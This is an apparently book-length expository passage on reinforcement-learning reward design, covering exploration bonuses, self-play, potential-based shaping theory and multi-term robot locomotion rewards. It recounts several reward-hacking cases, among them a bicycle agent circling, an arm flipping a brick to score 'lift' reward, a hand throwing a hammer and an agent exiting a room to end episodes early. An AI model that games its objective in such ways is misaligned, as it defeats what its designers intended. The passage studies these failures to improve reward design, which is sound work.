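An exploration bonus pays the agent for trying something new, whether or not it brings the task closer to success. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes the total reward as

r = rᵉ + β rⁱ

where rᵉ is the task reward, rⁱ is the bonus and β sets its weight. Some methods base the bonus on how badly a network predicts the next state, and others on how rarely the agent has visited the state. A common version of the second idea pays 1/√N for the Nth visit, so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Returns now differ between episodes even if every attempt at the task fails.

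*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) shows that the benefit of an exploration bonus varies by task. On MemoryS13, a sparse-reward task, one type of memory network reached the target score in all ten training runs with a bonus and in none of ten without one. On MysteryPath, another sparse-reward task, at most two of ten runs reached the target with a bonus, and a policy without memory did worse with one. On a third task, all ten runs succeeded even without a bonus.

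The bonus works only if it leads the agent to useful states. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that it would not help in the bit-flipping task because there are too many new states to visit. On the robot arm, a bonus for rarely visited positions led to some progress at sliding the puck and none on the other two tasks.

Randomness causes a different failure, known as the noisy-TV problem. If a screen randomly shows one of four equally likely symbols, no agent can predict the next one, so a bonus for surprise is as high on the millionth look as on the first. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that counting visits does not always avoid this problem. In a small test environment, a standard count-based bonus was higher in the long run for keeping a random display active than for carrying out an inspection. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*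 (2026) adds that, with camera images, visual details unrelated to the task can dominate the bonus.

Bonuses also change the agent's objective from the task reward to the sum of the task reward and the bonus, which *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns can bias it towards a worse policy. That paper instead sets the agent a series of subgoals based on what it has learned so far, and reports more efficient exploration in sparse-reward tasks with discrete states and actions. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that bonuses are inefficient because each visit to a state lowers its bonus, so the policy has to keep relearning where to go. It instead explores by tree search, which branches out from states already reached, without training a policy to maximise the bonus. The paper still describes systematic exploration with sparse rewards as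 poorly understood.

### Demonstrations and easier starts

Imitating demonstrations gives the agent a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. In the task with four actions and 20 steps, suppose an agent imitates a human well enough to choose the right action 90% of the time. It then completes the whole sequence with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about one episode in eight, instead of one in 10¹². The reward function is the same, but the agent now usually earns a reward within the first dozen episodes. Starting from a pretrained language model has the same advantage.

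Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 of their environments. Some of these policies were trained on human play and others on similar environments. They recalculated the effective horizon with the pretrained policy in place of random behaviour, and the result accurately predicted how much pretraining would change the amount of practice PPO needed.

However, somebody has to provide the demonstrations. For a robot, this can require expensive remote-control equipment, and some robots are too hard to steer by hand.

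An easier option is to begin some episodes close to success. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train the arm on the pick-and-place task until they recorded a single state in which it already held the box and started half of the training episodes there. They later found they didn't need the recording if some of the targets were on the table, where an arm that cannot grasp may still succeed.

Easier starts require the designer to put the environment into a chosen state. A simulator can often do this with one command, but on a physical robot somebody may have to place the box in the gripper thousands of times.

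### Self-play

In a two-player game, the agent can practise against a copy of itself. An untrained agent that plays only experts loses every game, so every return is −1 and the policy gradient is zero. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the games that aren't drawn, so its returns vary from the start, even though the reward for winning is just as sparse. The copy improves along with the agent, which keeps the games even. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* describes exploration as significantly harder without self-play.

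*Competitive Experience Replay* (Liu, Trott and colleagues, 2019) adds an opponent to tasks that have none, such as walking through a maze. Two agents, A and B, learn the same task. A loses a point for each state it visits that is close to one of B's, and B gains a point for the match. This scoring encourages A to go where B has not been and B to follow. The researchers keep only A at the end.

On two mazes with a four-legged robot, DDPG and PPO did poorly alone. The competition and hindsight replay each helped, and the two together gave the highest success rate. On 12 robot tasks, adding the competition to hindsight replay improved the results wherever they were not already near the maximum. It also beat a curiosity bonus on the four tasks where the researchers could compare them. But the extra points change the reward that agent A trains on, much as a bonus does, and training A requires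 training a second agent, B. The better version starts B from states that A has visited, which requires an environment that can reset to any state. Technical problems kept the researchers from using this version on the 12 robot tasks.

### The same reward with a better learner

When a training run fails, another algorithm may still be able to learn from the same reward. Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten real robot arms to stack oddly shaped objects. They used a sparse main reward, with separate rewards for subtasks such as grasping and lifting to make the experience more varied. After about 330,000 episodes, the success rate had levelled off at only 26%.

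The researchers then trained new networks on the recorded episodes, with the same rewards and no further practice, and the best succeeded in 92% of attempts. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to having all the data from the start. They could also use a larger network without risking fitting it too closely to the first few episodes. Adding another 70,000 episodes, collected while testing the new policies, and training once more raised success to 96%.

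The comparison makes the second stage look a little better than it is, because the researchers tried many settings on the robots and reported the best. Some of the improvement came from what the agent could sense. For one set of objects, the arm sometimes had to tip the lower object over gently before stacking. Adding force and torque readings to the input raised success on that set from 43% to 78%, with the reward and all other settings unchanged.

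Learnability depends on the learner as well as the reward, so a designer who already has a desirable reward has reason to try a better algorithm, starting policy or set of sensors before rewriting the reward. But training can still take a long time. The 400,000 stacking episodes, at up to 20 seconds each, total as much as 2,200 hours of robot time.

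## Reward shaping: hints along the way and when they change the task

If no better learner is available, the designer can add shaping rewards for progress. Premise 4 is that these hints easily change which behaviour scores best.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while steering it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it turned away. It learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards on the roughly half of each circle where it was heading towards the goal and was not punished on the other half.

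A corridor shows the size of the problem. An agent starts five steps from a goal that pays 10 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. As a hint, each step towards the goal earns 1, while a step back costs nothing. The agent can walk straight to the goal or step forward and back for ever:

- walking to the goal: (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9 + 9.6 = 14.5
- stepping forward and back: 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

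Each hint gives only a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal, but the agent can collect the same hint without limit, so the best policy never reaches the goal. The CoastRunners score had the same flaw, because the agent could keep earning points without finishing the race.

The designer could give a reward of −1 for each step back. Repeatedly stepping forward and back would then return 1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − … ≈ 0.5, much less than walking to the goal.

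### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this kind of repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives the usual reward plus the hint

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The theorem states that adding F to any reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever scores the designer chose. This is potential-based shaping.

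The proof adds up the hints. Over T steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the task never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the last potential drops out, as long as the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

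In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. The first step forward then earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and stepping back again earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. The totals are as follows.

| Behaviour | Return from the goal | Return from hints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 9.6 | 5 | 14.6 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 5 | 5 |

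Reaching the goal still scores 9.6 more, the same margin as without hints. Useless behaviour can still earn positive hints along the way. Standing still at the start, for instance, earns 0.05 per step, but over an endless episode this adds up to 5, the same total that every other behaviour gets from hints.

Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the same subtraction applies to every policy, not just the best one. A policy that falls one point short of the best return with the hints also falls one point short without them, so an agent that learns imperfectly is no worse off.

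### Are other hints always unsafe?

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary for a hint to be safe in every environment. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy best. Other hints can still be safe in a particular environment, but the designer needs to know more about that environment to rule this out.

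For example, in the original corridor, walking to the goal would have the highest return if the hint for each step forward were less than about 0.2 instead of 1, with still no penalty for steps back. This limit falls to about 0.1 if the goal reward is 5 instead of 10, and to about 0.02 if the goal reward stays at 10 but the discount factor is 0.999. With a hint of 0.15, walking to the goal has the highest return only in the first of these three cases.

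Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies when the environment's dynamics are fixed. A changed reward R' belongs to this set if there is some function Ψ over states for which

E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were best under the original reward. This set is much larger than potential-based shaping. However, a designer who wants to check a hint this way needs to know which actions are best in each state, and in that case there is little left to learn. The potential form needs no such knowledge.

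### The end of an episode

The proof holds only if the potential is zero in the state that ends the episode. Otherwise, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the return and acts as a bonus or penalty for ending in that state.

Suppose a car's potential is the number of metres it has covered, and there is no discounting. The car crashes after 500 metres. If the crashed state keeps its potential of 500, the hints add up to 500, while a parked car gets none, so the hints favour crashing. If the designer sets the potential of the crashed state to zero, the last hint is −500, which cancels the earlier ones. Both cars then get a total of zero from hints, and only the task reward separates them.

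*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) applies the same rule to episodes cut off after a fixed number of steps. This is easy to miss because the agent may be in an ordinary state when time runs out. If a neural network learns the potential during training, the designer has to force it to zero at the end of each episode, because training does not ensure this.

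### Hints as a choice of starting values

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how soon an agent finds it. To explain how potential-based hints affect learning, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents, each with a table of estimates for every action in every state. One agent starts with all its estimates at zero and receives the hints. The other receives no hints, but its estimates for each state start at that state's potential.

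In the corridor, both agents take one step forward from the start. The first agent's estimate is 0 and it receives a hint of 1.04, so its error is 1.04. The second agent's estimate is −5, and it receives no hint but moves to a state it values at −4, so its error is also 0.99 × (−4) − (−5) = 1.04. Wiewiora proves by induction that the two agents make identical updates as long as they have the same experiences, so their estimates always differ by exactly the potential. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so the two agents behave the same way if they choose by comparing actions, as nearly all the usual methods do.

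Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge into the initial value function is thus equivalent to potential-based shaping, at least for an agent that stores its value estimates in a table. Wiewiora recommends setting the table's initial values directly, which is easier than changing the reward. A deep network has no such table, and its initial estimates come from random weights, so shaping is still useful there.

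The equivalence also explains how a safe hint can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal quickly. If the starting estimates are below the true values, the time to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are above the true values and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially.

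Minus the distance to the goal is too low a potential, because it corresponds to starting estimates between −5 and −1, while the true values in the corridor are between 9.6 and 10. Suppose there is a wall behind the start. An agent that bumps into it stays in place and receives a hint of 0.05. This raises its estimate for bumping above those for untried actions, which are still zero, so it keeps bumping until a random action moves it elsewhere. The best policy is still to walk to the goal, but the agent may take a long time to learn it.

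### A constant that should not matter

The designer can fix this by adding 10 to the potential of every state except the goal. The hint for bumping into the wall becomes 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05, so the agent moves on to other actions. A step forward from the start still earns 0.94. The change lowers the return of every policy by 10, so their ranking stays the same.

Müller and Kudenko derive a general condition for such shifts. Let Q₀ be the initial estimate for every action. The task reward and the hint should add up to more than (1 − γ)Q₀ on a step to a state with a higher potential, and to no more than that on any other step. The agent's first experience of each action then pushes its estimate in the right direction. If the task gives the same reward on nearly every step, the designer can usually meet the condition by adding a constant to the potential.

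They tested this in a grid world whose only reward was 1 for reaching the far corner. The potential was based on the distance to that corner, so it contained everything the agent needed to know. They tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1 with different shifts. For each starting estimate, only the shift that met the condition led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

Even a perfect potential failed when it did not suit the agent's starting estimates. In a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the true value of each state under the best policy as its potential, so the best action in each state earns zero and every other action earns less. Q-learning did not converge within 100,000 steps when its estimates started at −1 or 1. If they start at 1, every action earns less than its estimate, and the agent has to try them all, possibly several times. An agent that starts at −1 may settle on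 whichever poor action it tried first.

They then tested shifts in the potentials using DQN on two standard control tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, lowering every potential by 100 except at the end of an episode adds 100 to the reward for the last step and 1 to the reward for every other step.

| Task | Task reward | Potential | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: rock a car out of a valley | −1 per step | Rises with speed | Adding 1 per step gave the best policies. Only this and no shift at all solved the task reliably |
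| Cart Pole: keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 1 per step | Rises as the pole gets closer to vertical | Without a shift, or with one that lowered the reward per step, the agent learned faster than without hints. With any shift that raised it, the agent scored near zero |

The contrast probably comes from how episodes end. In Mountain Car, an episode ends early only if the car reaches the top, so a large reward for ending it encourages the agent to get there. In Cart Pole, an episode ends early when the agent drops the pole or leaves the track, so the same shift rewards failing quickly.

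The theorem still applies to all these agents, because they would settle on the same best policy with enough training. In practice, whether they learned the task at all depended on the constant. The experiments show that a designer cannot ignore the constant, but they cover only small tasks and one deep learning algorithm, so they do not show how much it matters elsewhere.

### Finding a good potential

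The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because the agent then only has to look one step ahead. In the corridor, this potential is 10 next to the goal, 9.9 one step further away, and so on. With the hint and the goal reward added together, every step forward earns zero, and the first step back towards the start earns about −0.19. But the designer must already have solved the task to know these values.

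The practical alternative is to guess the potential. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this for a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent that heads for the goal gets about 0.8 steps closer per move, so it needs about ten moves from a cell eight steps away, and that cell's potential is −10. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Ng and colleagues set a rough potential by assuming that the five stages take equally long and that the agent is always halfway through the current one. If the whole trip takes about 40 moves and the agent has two flags, 2.5 of the five stages remain, so the potential is −20.

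Both guesses rely on a clear measure of progress. A robot that has to walk around a table to reach a door must first move further from the door, so hints based on minus the straight-line distance would penalise the correct first steps. The theorem guarantees that the best policy still goes around the table, but the hints make that policy harder to find.

Discounting causes another problem when each step changes the potential only slightly. For example, a robot arm's potential might be minus its distance from a target in millimetres, with a discount factor of 0.99. At a distance of 200 millimetres, moving one millimetre closer earns 2.99, and moving one millimetre away earns 1.01. Both hints are positive because discounting shrinks the negative potential by 1%, about two millimetres here, which outweighs the one-millimetre step. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential gives some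 hints with the wrong sign. As a partial remedy, they propose a potential that grows exponentially with progress. With the right constant added, whether a hint has the correct sign depends on the size of the step but not on where the agent takes it.

### How much hints can help

Theoretical results cover whether hints are safe much more fully than whether they help. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, treats these as separate questions and finds only partial answers to the second.

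Laud and DeJong showed that an agent needs less practice if hints shorten the reward horizon. In 2022, Gupta and colleagues combined hints with an algorithm that seeks out novel states. According to the review, they proved that certain hints reduce how much experience the agent needs. Both results assume that the hints already contain good information about the task.

Dai's factor-of-two limit on the effect of potential-based shaping applies only to a worst-case measure. An ordinary learner can gain or lose far more, as Müller and Kudenko's grid worlds show. The review also reports a 2023 paper by Gupta and colleagues that identified settings where potential-based shaping substantially worsened performance.

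None of these results lets a designer calculate in advance how long a deep network will take to learn from a given set of hints, so premise 5 still holds on that point.

### Hints that change during training

A designer may want to change the hints as the agent improves, for instance by using the agent's own value estimates as the potential. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this can be safe. The hint for step k must use the potential in force when the agent leaves the old state and the one in force when it arrives in the new state:

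F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s)

The sum then cancels as before, because each state has the same potential when the agent leaves as when it arrived. If the program instead raised a state's potential from 3 to 7 between arrival and departure, the agent would gain 3 on arriving and lose 7 on leaving, so the sum would no longer cancel.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* compares this with other ways of changing the reward during training. It draws on papers found by following citations rather than by a systematic search, so it is a guide to the main results but not a complete count of work in the field.

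| Kind of changing hint | What theory establishes |
|---|---|
| A potential that changes, with each step using the matching versions | The best policy stays the same |
| Some methods whose hints or advice fade as the agent gains experience | The agent reaches the original best policy in the limit, under certain conditions |
| Hints that a second program adjusts to raise the task reward | Usually nothing, although the program does check the hints against the real task |
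| Exploration bonuses without a correction | Usually nothing, and the bonus can change the best policy |

Forbes and colleagues developed corrections for exploration bonuses. One method subtracts every bonus by the end of the episode, so collecting them cannot increase the agent's total reward. A later method uses the agent's value estimates to adjust each bonus so that the best actions stay best. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, the later method kept the benefit of exploring, whereas agents trained with the earlier corrections did no better than an agent without bonuses. The guarantee that the best actions stay best assumes that training eventually settles on a stable policy.

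Such proofs can contain errors in their details. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice into a changing potential and claimed that the best policy would stay the same. Behboudian and colleagues later showed, by proof and by experiment, that the best policy can change.

A changing potential causes a further problem for algorithms that reuse old experience, such as DQN, which stores each step with its reward and trains on it again much later. If the program keeps the original hints, the network learns from a mixture of hints from different times. If it recalculates them all with the current potential, each set of hints is safe by itself, but the network's target changes whenever the potential does. If it updates the potential of the new state but not the old one, the hints no longer cancel and the theorem does not apply. The review found no controlled study of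 which choice works best. Müller and Kudenko claim in a 2026 preprint that the theorem covers a potential learned from an image-and-language model, but the review could not confirm this because their description leaves unclear how they recalculate the stored hints.

The review recommends evaluating hints that change during training by comparing them with no hints, with the best fixed potential, and with the same hints frozen partway through training. Without the last two comparisons, an experimenter cannot tell whether the agent benefited from the changes or just from having hints.

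### Why designers use other hints

It is not clear how often practitioners use the safe form. Müller and Kudenko describe it as widely used and cite research that builds potentials from plans, formal task descriptions and demonstrations. Knox and colleagues reviewed driving papers and found that 13 of 19 rewards contained hints with no argument that they were harmless, which suggests that applied work is different. That evidence covers only one field and stops in 2021.

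One obstacle to using the theorem is that it requires a task reward written separately from the hints. Many designers instead mix goals and hints in a single weighted sum, as in the driving papers, so there is no original best policy to preserve. The same is true when a network learns the whole reward from human judgements.

A second obstacle is that potentials score only states, so they can't express many hints about actions, such as a penalty for jerky steering. Potential-based hints also cancel over time. A car that gains potential by moving to the centre of its lane loses it on leaving, so the hints cannot make staying in the centre worthwhile in itself. If the designer wants staying in the centre to be worthwhile in itself, the task reward should include it, where it can change the best policy.

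Convenience probably matters as well. The safe form requires a potential, a suitable constant and correct handling of the end of each episode, and a rougher hint may be good enough. For example, a designer who has never heard of the theorem can think of rewarding each step forward and penalizing each step back by the same amount. This rule is exactly potential-based when there is no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 it is only approximately so, but it still makes the corridor agent walk to the goal.

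Rewarding the agent for being close to the goal is much riskier than rewarding it for getting closer. Suppose each step in the corridor earns 5 minus the new distance, on top of the 10 for the goal. Walking to the goal returns about 24, while walking to the cell next to it and then stepping back and forth returns about 346. The Reacher benchmark also rewards closeness, but its arm is supposed to stay at the target, so hovering near the target is the task.

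## Penalties, weights and room to learn

Most rewards for practical tasks combine hints with penalties for behaviour such as falling over, wasting energy or moving jerkily. Penalties are meant to change which behaviour scores best, but they also affect the agent while it is learning. A penalty may discourage the clumsy attempts through which the agent would have improved, or impose a worse method than it would have found by itself.

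### Leaving the room

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal in a room within 200 steps. It receives a penalty of 0.1 for each step, to make it hurry, and a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. If it walks out of the room, the episode ends with no further reward or penalty. Rewards are not discounted.

A competent robot that arrives in 40 steps has a return of 10 − 4 = 6, while a robot that never reaches the goal cannot score above zero. The reward is therefore desirable. A beginner might reach the goal in one attempt out of a hundred, and then only at the last moment. Its expected returns are:

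- staying: 0.99 × (−20) + 0.01 × (10 − 20) = −19.9
- leaving at step 5: 5 × (−0.1) = −0.5

So the beginner learns to leave and then gets no more practice at finding the goal, much like the car that stops driving under a heavy crash penalty. The reward is desirable but not learnable from this starting policy.

A little more skill would not make staying better than leaving. Even if each success took only 40 steps, the robot would have to succeed in three out of four attempts for staying to match leaving's score of −0.5 (0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 20 = −0.5). A robot that always reaches the goal but needs 150 steps gets −5, so it would also do better to leave.

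Irpan heard of a real case from a coworker, whose agent had to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Negative rewards were common and positive ones were too hard to get, so the agent learned to end the episode as fast as it could.

The designer could add a penalty of 20 for leaving, which makes leaving slightly worse than staying. Another fix is to remove the step penalty and use a discount factor of 0.99. Reaching the goal after 40 steps then returns about 6.8 and reaching it after 150 steps about 2.2, while leaving and failing both return 0. Faster arrival still earns a higher return, but leaving is no longer better than staying and failing. With either fix, the robot still has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn the way.

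### Stacking one brick on another

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) contains a well-documented reward with several terms. A simulated arm was trained to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on a second one within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise. The version that worked gives a reward at every step based on how far the arm has got with the task.

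| Situation | Reward per step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hand away from the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as the fingers get closer | Guides the hand to the brick |
| Fingers around the brick | 0.125 | Marks the end of the reach |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as it nears its place on the second brick | Rewards lifting, then guides the brick to its place |
| Bricks stacked | 1 | The task itself |

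The two sliding terms use the formula 1 − tanh²(w × distance), which is 1 at the target and falls smoothly towards 0 as the distance grows. The constant w determines how far from the target the reward still changes enough to guide the arm's learning.

Popov and colleagues also tried reward functions with fewer terms. With rewards only for lifting and stacking, the arm learned to lift the brick, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made it learn to lift much sooner, but it learned to stack only with the full set of terms.

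The weights have to increase from stage to stage, but this alone does not make the next stage worth attempting. Suppose the arm holds the brick just above its place with 100 steps left. Holding it there earns about 50. Lowering it earns about 100 if the bricks stack, and about 12.5 if the brick falls and the arm can only reach for it again. The attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 43% of the time. Without the guiding term, holding the brick would earn 25, and a success rate of 14% would be enough. The guiding term helps bring the brick into position, but it also makes lowering the brick riskier for an untrained agent, which gives up more reward if it fails.

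Popov and colleagues had a similar problem. In one version, the arm did not stack the brick because it would have lost the reward for grasping before it received the reward for stacking. In another, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip unsuitable for stacking.

The best-known failure came from a measurement error. The reward for lifting a brick used the height of the wrong point, which Irpan identifies as the brick's bottom face. The arm collected the reward by tipping the brick upside down, which raised that face a full brick's height above the table.

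The finished system learned the whole task in fewer than 10 million steps, equivalent to less than ten hours on 16 robots. It stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions, all in simulation. When episodes began at points along a trained controller's path, the pass-or-fail reward was enough, and training took about a tenth as long.

Like the distance reward in Reacher, the hints required exact positions, which a physical robot may not have. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) trained expert policies in simulation with a shaped reward, then trained a camera-based policy to imitate them. They improved that policy on data from real robots, using a reward based only on whether the objects were stacked. In their tests, a stack had to be standing at the end of the episode, because the arm sometimes stacked the objects briefly by accident.

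### The hammer and the nail

Fixing one fault in a reward can expose another. Irpan retells a story from a researcher's talk about a simulated robot hand that had to hammer in a nail. The first reward measured how far the nail had gone in, and the hand punched it in without using the hammer. The researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer and trained again, and the hand picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail. Irpan warns that his stories are second-hand and that he has seen no videos of them.

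Whether the first result was a failure depends on why the designer wanted a hammer. If only the nail mattered, the hand had succeeded, and the extra term ruled out a method that worked. If the policy was meant for a physical hand that could break, the reward lacked a direct penalty on the force at the fingers. The designer instead rewarded picking up the hammer, which prescribed part of one solution, and the hand found another way to complete it.

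### Twenty-two terms for walking

Rewards for walking robots show how far this process can go. *Booster Gym* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents software for training a humanoid robot, the Booster T1, to walk at a commanded speed in any direction. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of 22 terms.

| Purpose | Terms and weights |
|---|---|
| Follow the command | Forward speed 1, sideways speed 1, turning speed 0.5 |
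| Stay up | Survival 0.025 |
| Keep the torso steady | Height error −20, tilt −5, vertical speed −2, rocking −0.2, acceleration −0.0001 |
| Save effort | Torque −0.0002, torque relative to the motor's maximum −0.01, power −0.0002 |
| Move smoothly | Change of action −1, joint speed −0.0001, joint acceleration −0.0000001 |
| Avoid damage | Joint beyond its limit −1, collision −1 |
| Step properly | Foot raised on schedule 3, slipping −0.1, foot turned away from the body's direction −1, foot rolled sideways −0.1, feet too close together −1 |

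Wang and colleagues explain that the speed terms make the robot go where the user wants, the stepping reward encourages it to move its legs, and the penalties cover posture, energy use and general performance.

You can't tell from the weights alone which terms matter most, because the terms have different units. If height is in metres and torque in newton-metres, a torso 10 centimetres too low adds a penalty of 20 × 0.1² = 0.2 per step. Ten joints that each exert 10 newton-metres add the same penalty, 0.0002 × 10 × 10² = 0.2, although the height weight is 100,000 times the torque weight. Three of the terms also overlap because they all penalize effort, so doubling one of their weights does not double the total penalty on effort.

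The largest positive weight rewards a method, lifting the feet on a schedule, rather than the task of matching the commanded speeds. Raising a foot while the schedule calls for it earns 3 per step, more than the 2.5 for matching all three speeds perfectly. This prevents the robot from shuffling or standing still, but it also fixes the rhythm of its steps.

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) leaves this choice to the robot. Early in training, the simulation tilts gravity to make walking easier, and an extra reward is the same for any forward speed within a set band. The robot gets nothing extra for standing still, moving backwards or speeding up beyond the band. Within the band, the term does not prescribe an exact speed, rhythm or step length. The policy may still start to hop early in training, so another temporary term penalises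 having both feet in the air. The extra terms fade out with the tilt, while the ordinary walking reward stays.

Even a simple term such as survival needs the right weight. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for each step a simulated two-legged walker went without falling, and tested the resulting policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. Trained without a bonus, the agent struggled to discover a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the other terms.

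A simple example suggests why a large bonus is a problem. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step earns the bonus for standing still or the bonus plus 1 for walking. To match the total reward for standing still throughout the episode, a walker that falls has to last 500 steps if the bonus is 1, and 833 steps if it is 5.

### Do walking rewards need so many terms?

The T1 robot walked in all directions and on a 10-degree slope after training in simulation. This shows that the 22-term reward can work, but not that every term is necessary. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained the same type of robot, and a second humanoid, with fewer than ten terms. They kept only these:

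- rewards for matching the commanded speed and turning rate
- a reward for lifting the feet to a suitable height
- a reward for each step without a fall
- penalties for extreme joint positions, crossed or non-parallel feet, a tilted torso and abrupt changes of action

Training took 15 minutes on a single graphics card, and the policies could handle rough ground and pushes. Most of the speed came from the simulator and off-policy algorithms that reuse experience, so the speed is not by itself evidence for the short reward. However, the same reward terms also worked with PPO and needed almost no changes between the two robots.

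Seo and colleagues argue that rewards with many terms are hard to tune and often make training brittle. They did not train with a 20-term reward for comparison, so they have shown that a short reward is sufficient, but not that it is better. A shorter reward does leave the designer fewer weights to tune. With three candidate values for each weight, eight terms allow 6,561 combinations, while 22 terms allow about 31 billion.

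### Raising penalties as the agent improves

Seo and colleagues start with light penalties and increase them as episodes get longer, which happens as the robot learns to stay upright. They report that this makes exploration considerably easier.

The room example shows how light a penalty may have to be at first. If the robot succeeds with probability p and takes 40 steps when it does, staying scores better than leaving at step 5 only if the cost per step is below

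10p / (195 − 160p)

| Chance of success | Highest cost per step at which staying pays |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 0.006 |
| 25% | 0.016 |
| 50% | 0.043 |
| 75% | 0.1 |

A robot that has just started learning can tolerate only about a two-hundredth of the final penalty. If the designer raises the penalty on a fixed timetable and the robot learns more slowly than expected, it will start to leave the room again. Raising the penalty only as the robot's performance improves avoids this.

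*Shape Your Body* (2026) uses such a schedule in a project that trained policies for up to 50 legged robots. The reward has 23 terms, and the program computes it in two stages:

sum = tracking + c × (small survival reward − penalties)

reward = max(sum, 0) + c × (second small survival reward)

The coefficient c starts at 0 and rises to 1 as the robots perform better. At first, the reward depends only on how well the robots track the commanded speed. Raising c also widens the range of robot designs in training, so the task gets harder in two ways at once.

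The second line addresses early exits. If penalties exceed the other rewards, max(sum, 0) replaces the negative total with zero, so the robot has no further losses to avoid by falling over. Wang and colleagues use the same rule for the T1 and give this reason for it. The disadvantage is that the reward does not distinguish a poor step with a total of −0.5 from a terrible one with −5, since both receive zero. The rule does not apply to the second survival reward, so once c is above zero, the robot still earns something for staying up.

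The designer has to choose the initial and final penalties, the measure of progress and how fast the penalties increase. If they increase too late, a robot that learned to hop while hopping carried little penalty may be stuck in a local optimum, which is a reason to apply some penalties from the start. Wang and colleagues also make the task easier at first by commanding low speeds and raising them during training.

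### Limits instead of weights

A designer who doesn't know how much a collision should cost may still know how many collisions are acceptable. Constrained reinforcement learning uses this knowledge directly. The agent maximises its return J(π) subject to a limit on each unwanted quantity:

maximise J(π), subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k

Cₖ(π) is the expected amount of the unwanted quantity under policy π, and dₖ is its limit. A common way to solve this problem is to combine everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

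L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λₖ (Cₖ(π) − dₖ), with every λₖ ≥ 0

Each multiplier λₖ acts as a penalty weight, but the program adjusts it during training:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η (Cₖ(π) − dₖ))

Here η is a step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it.

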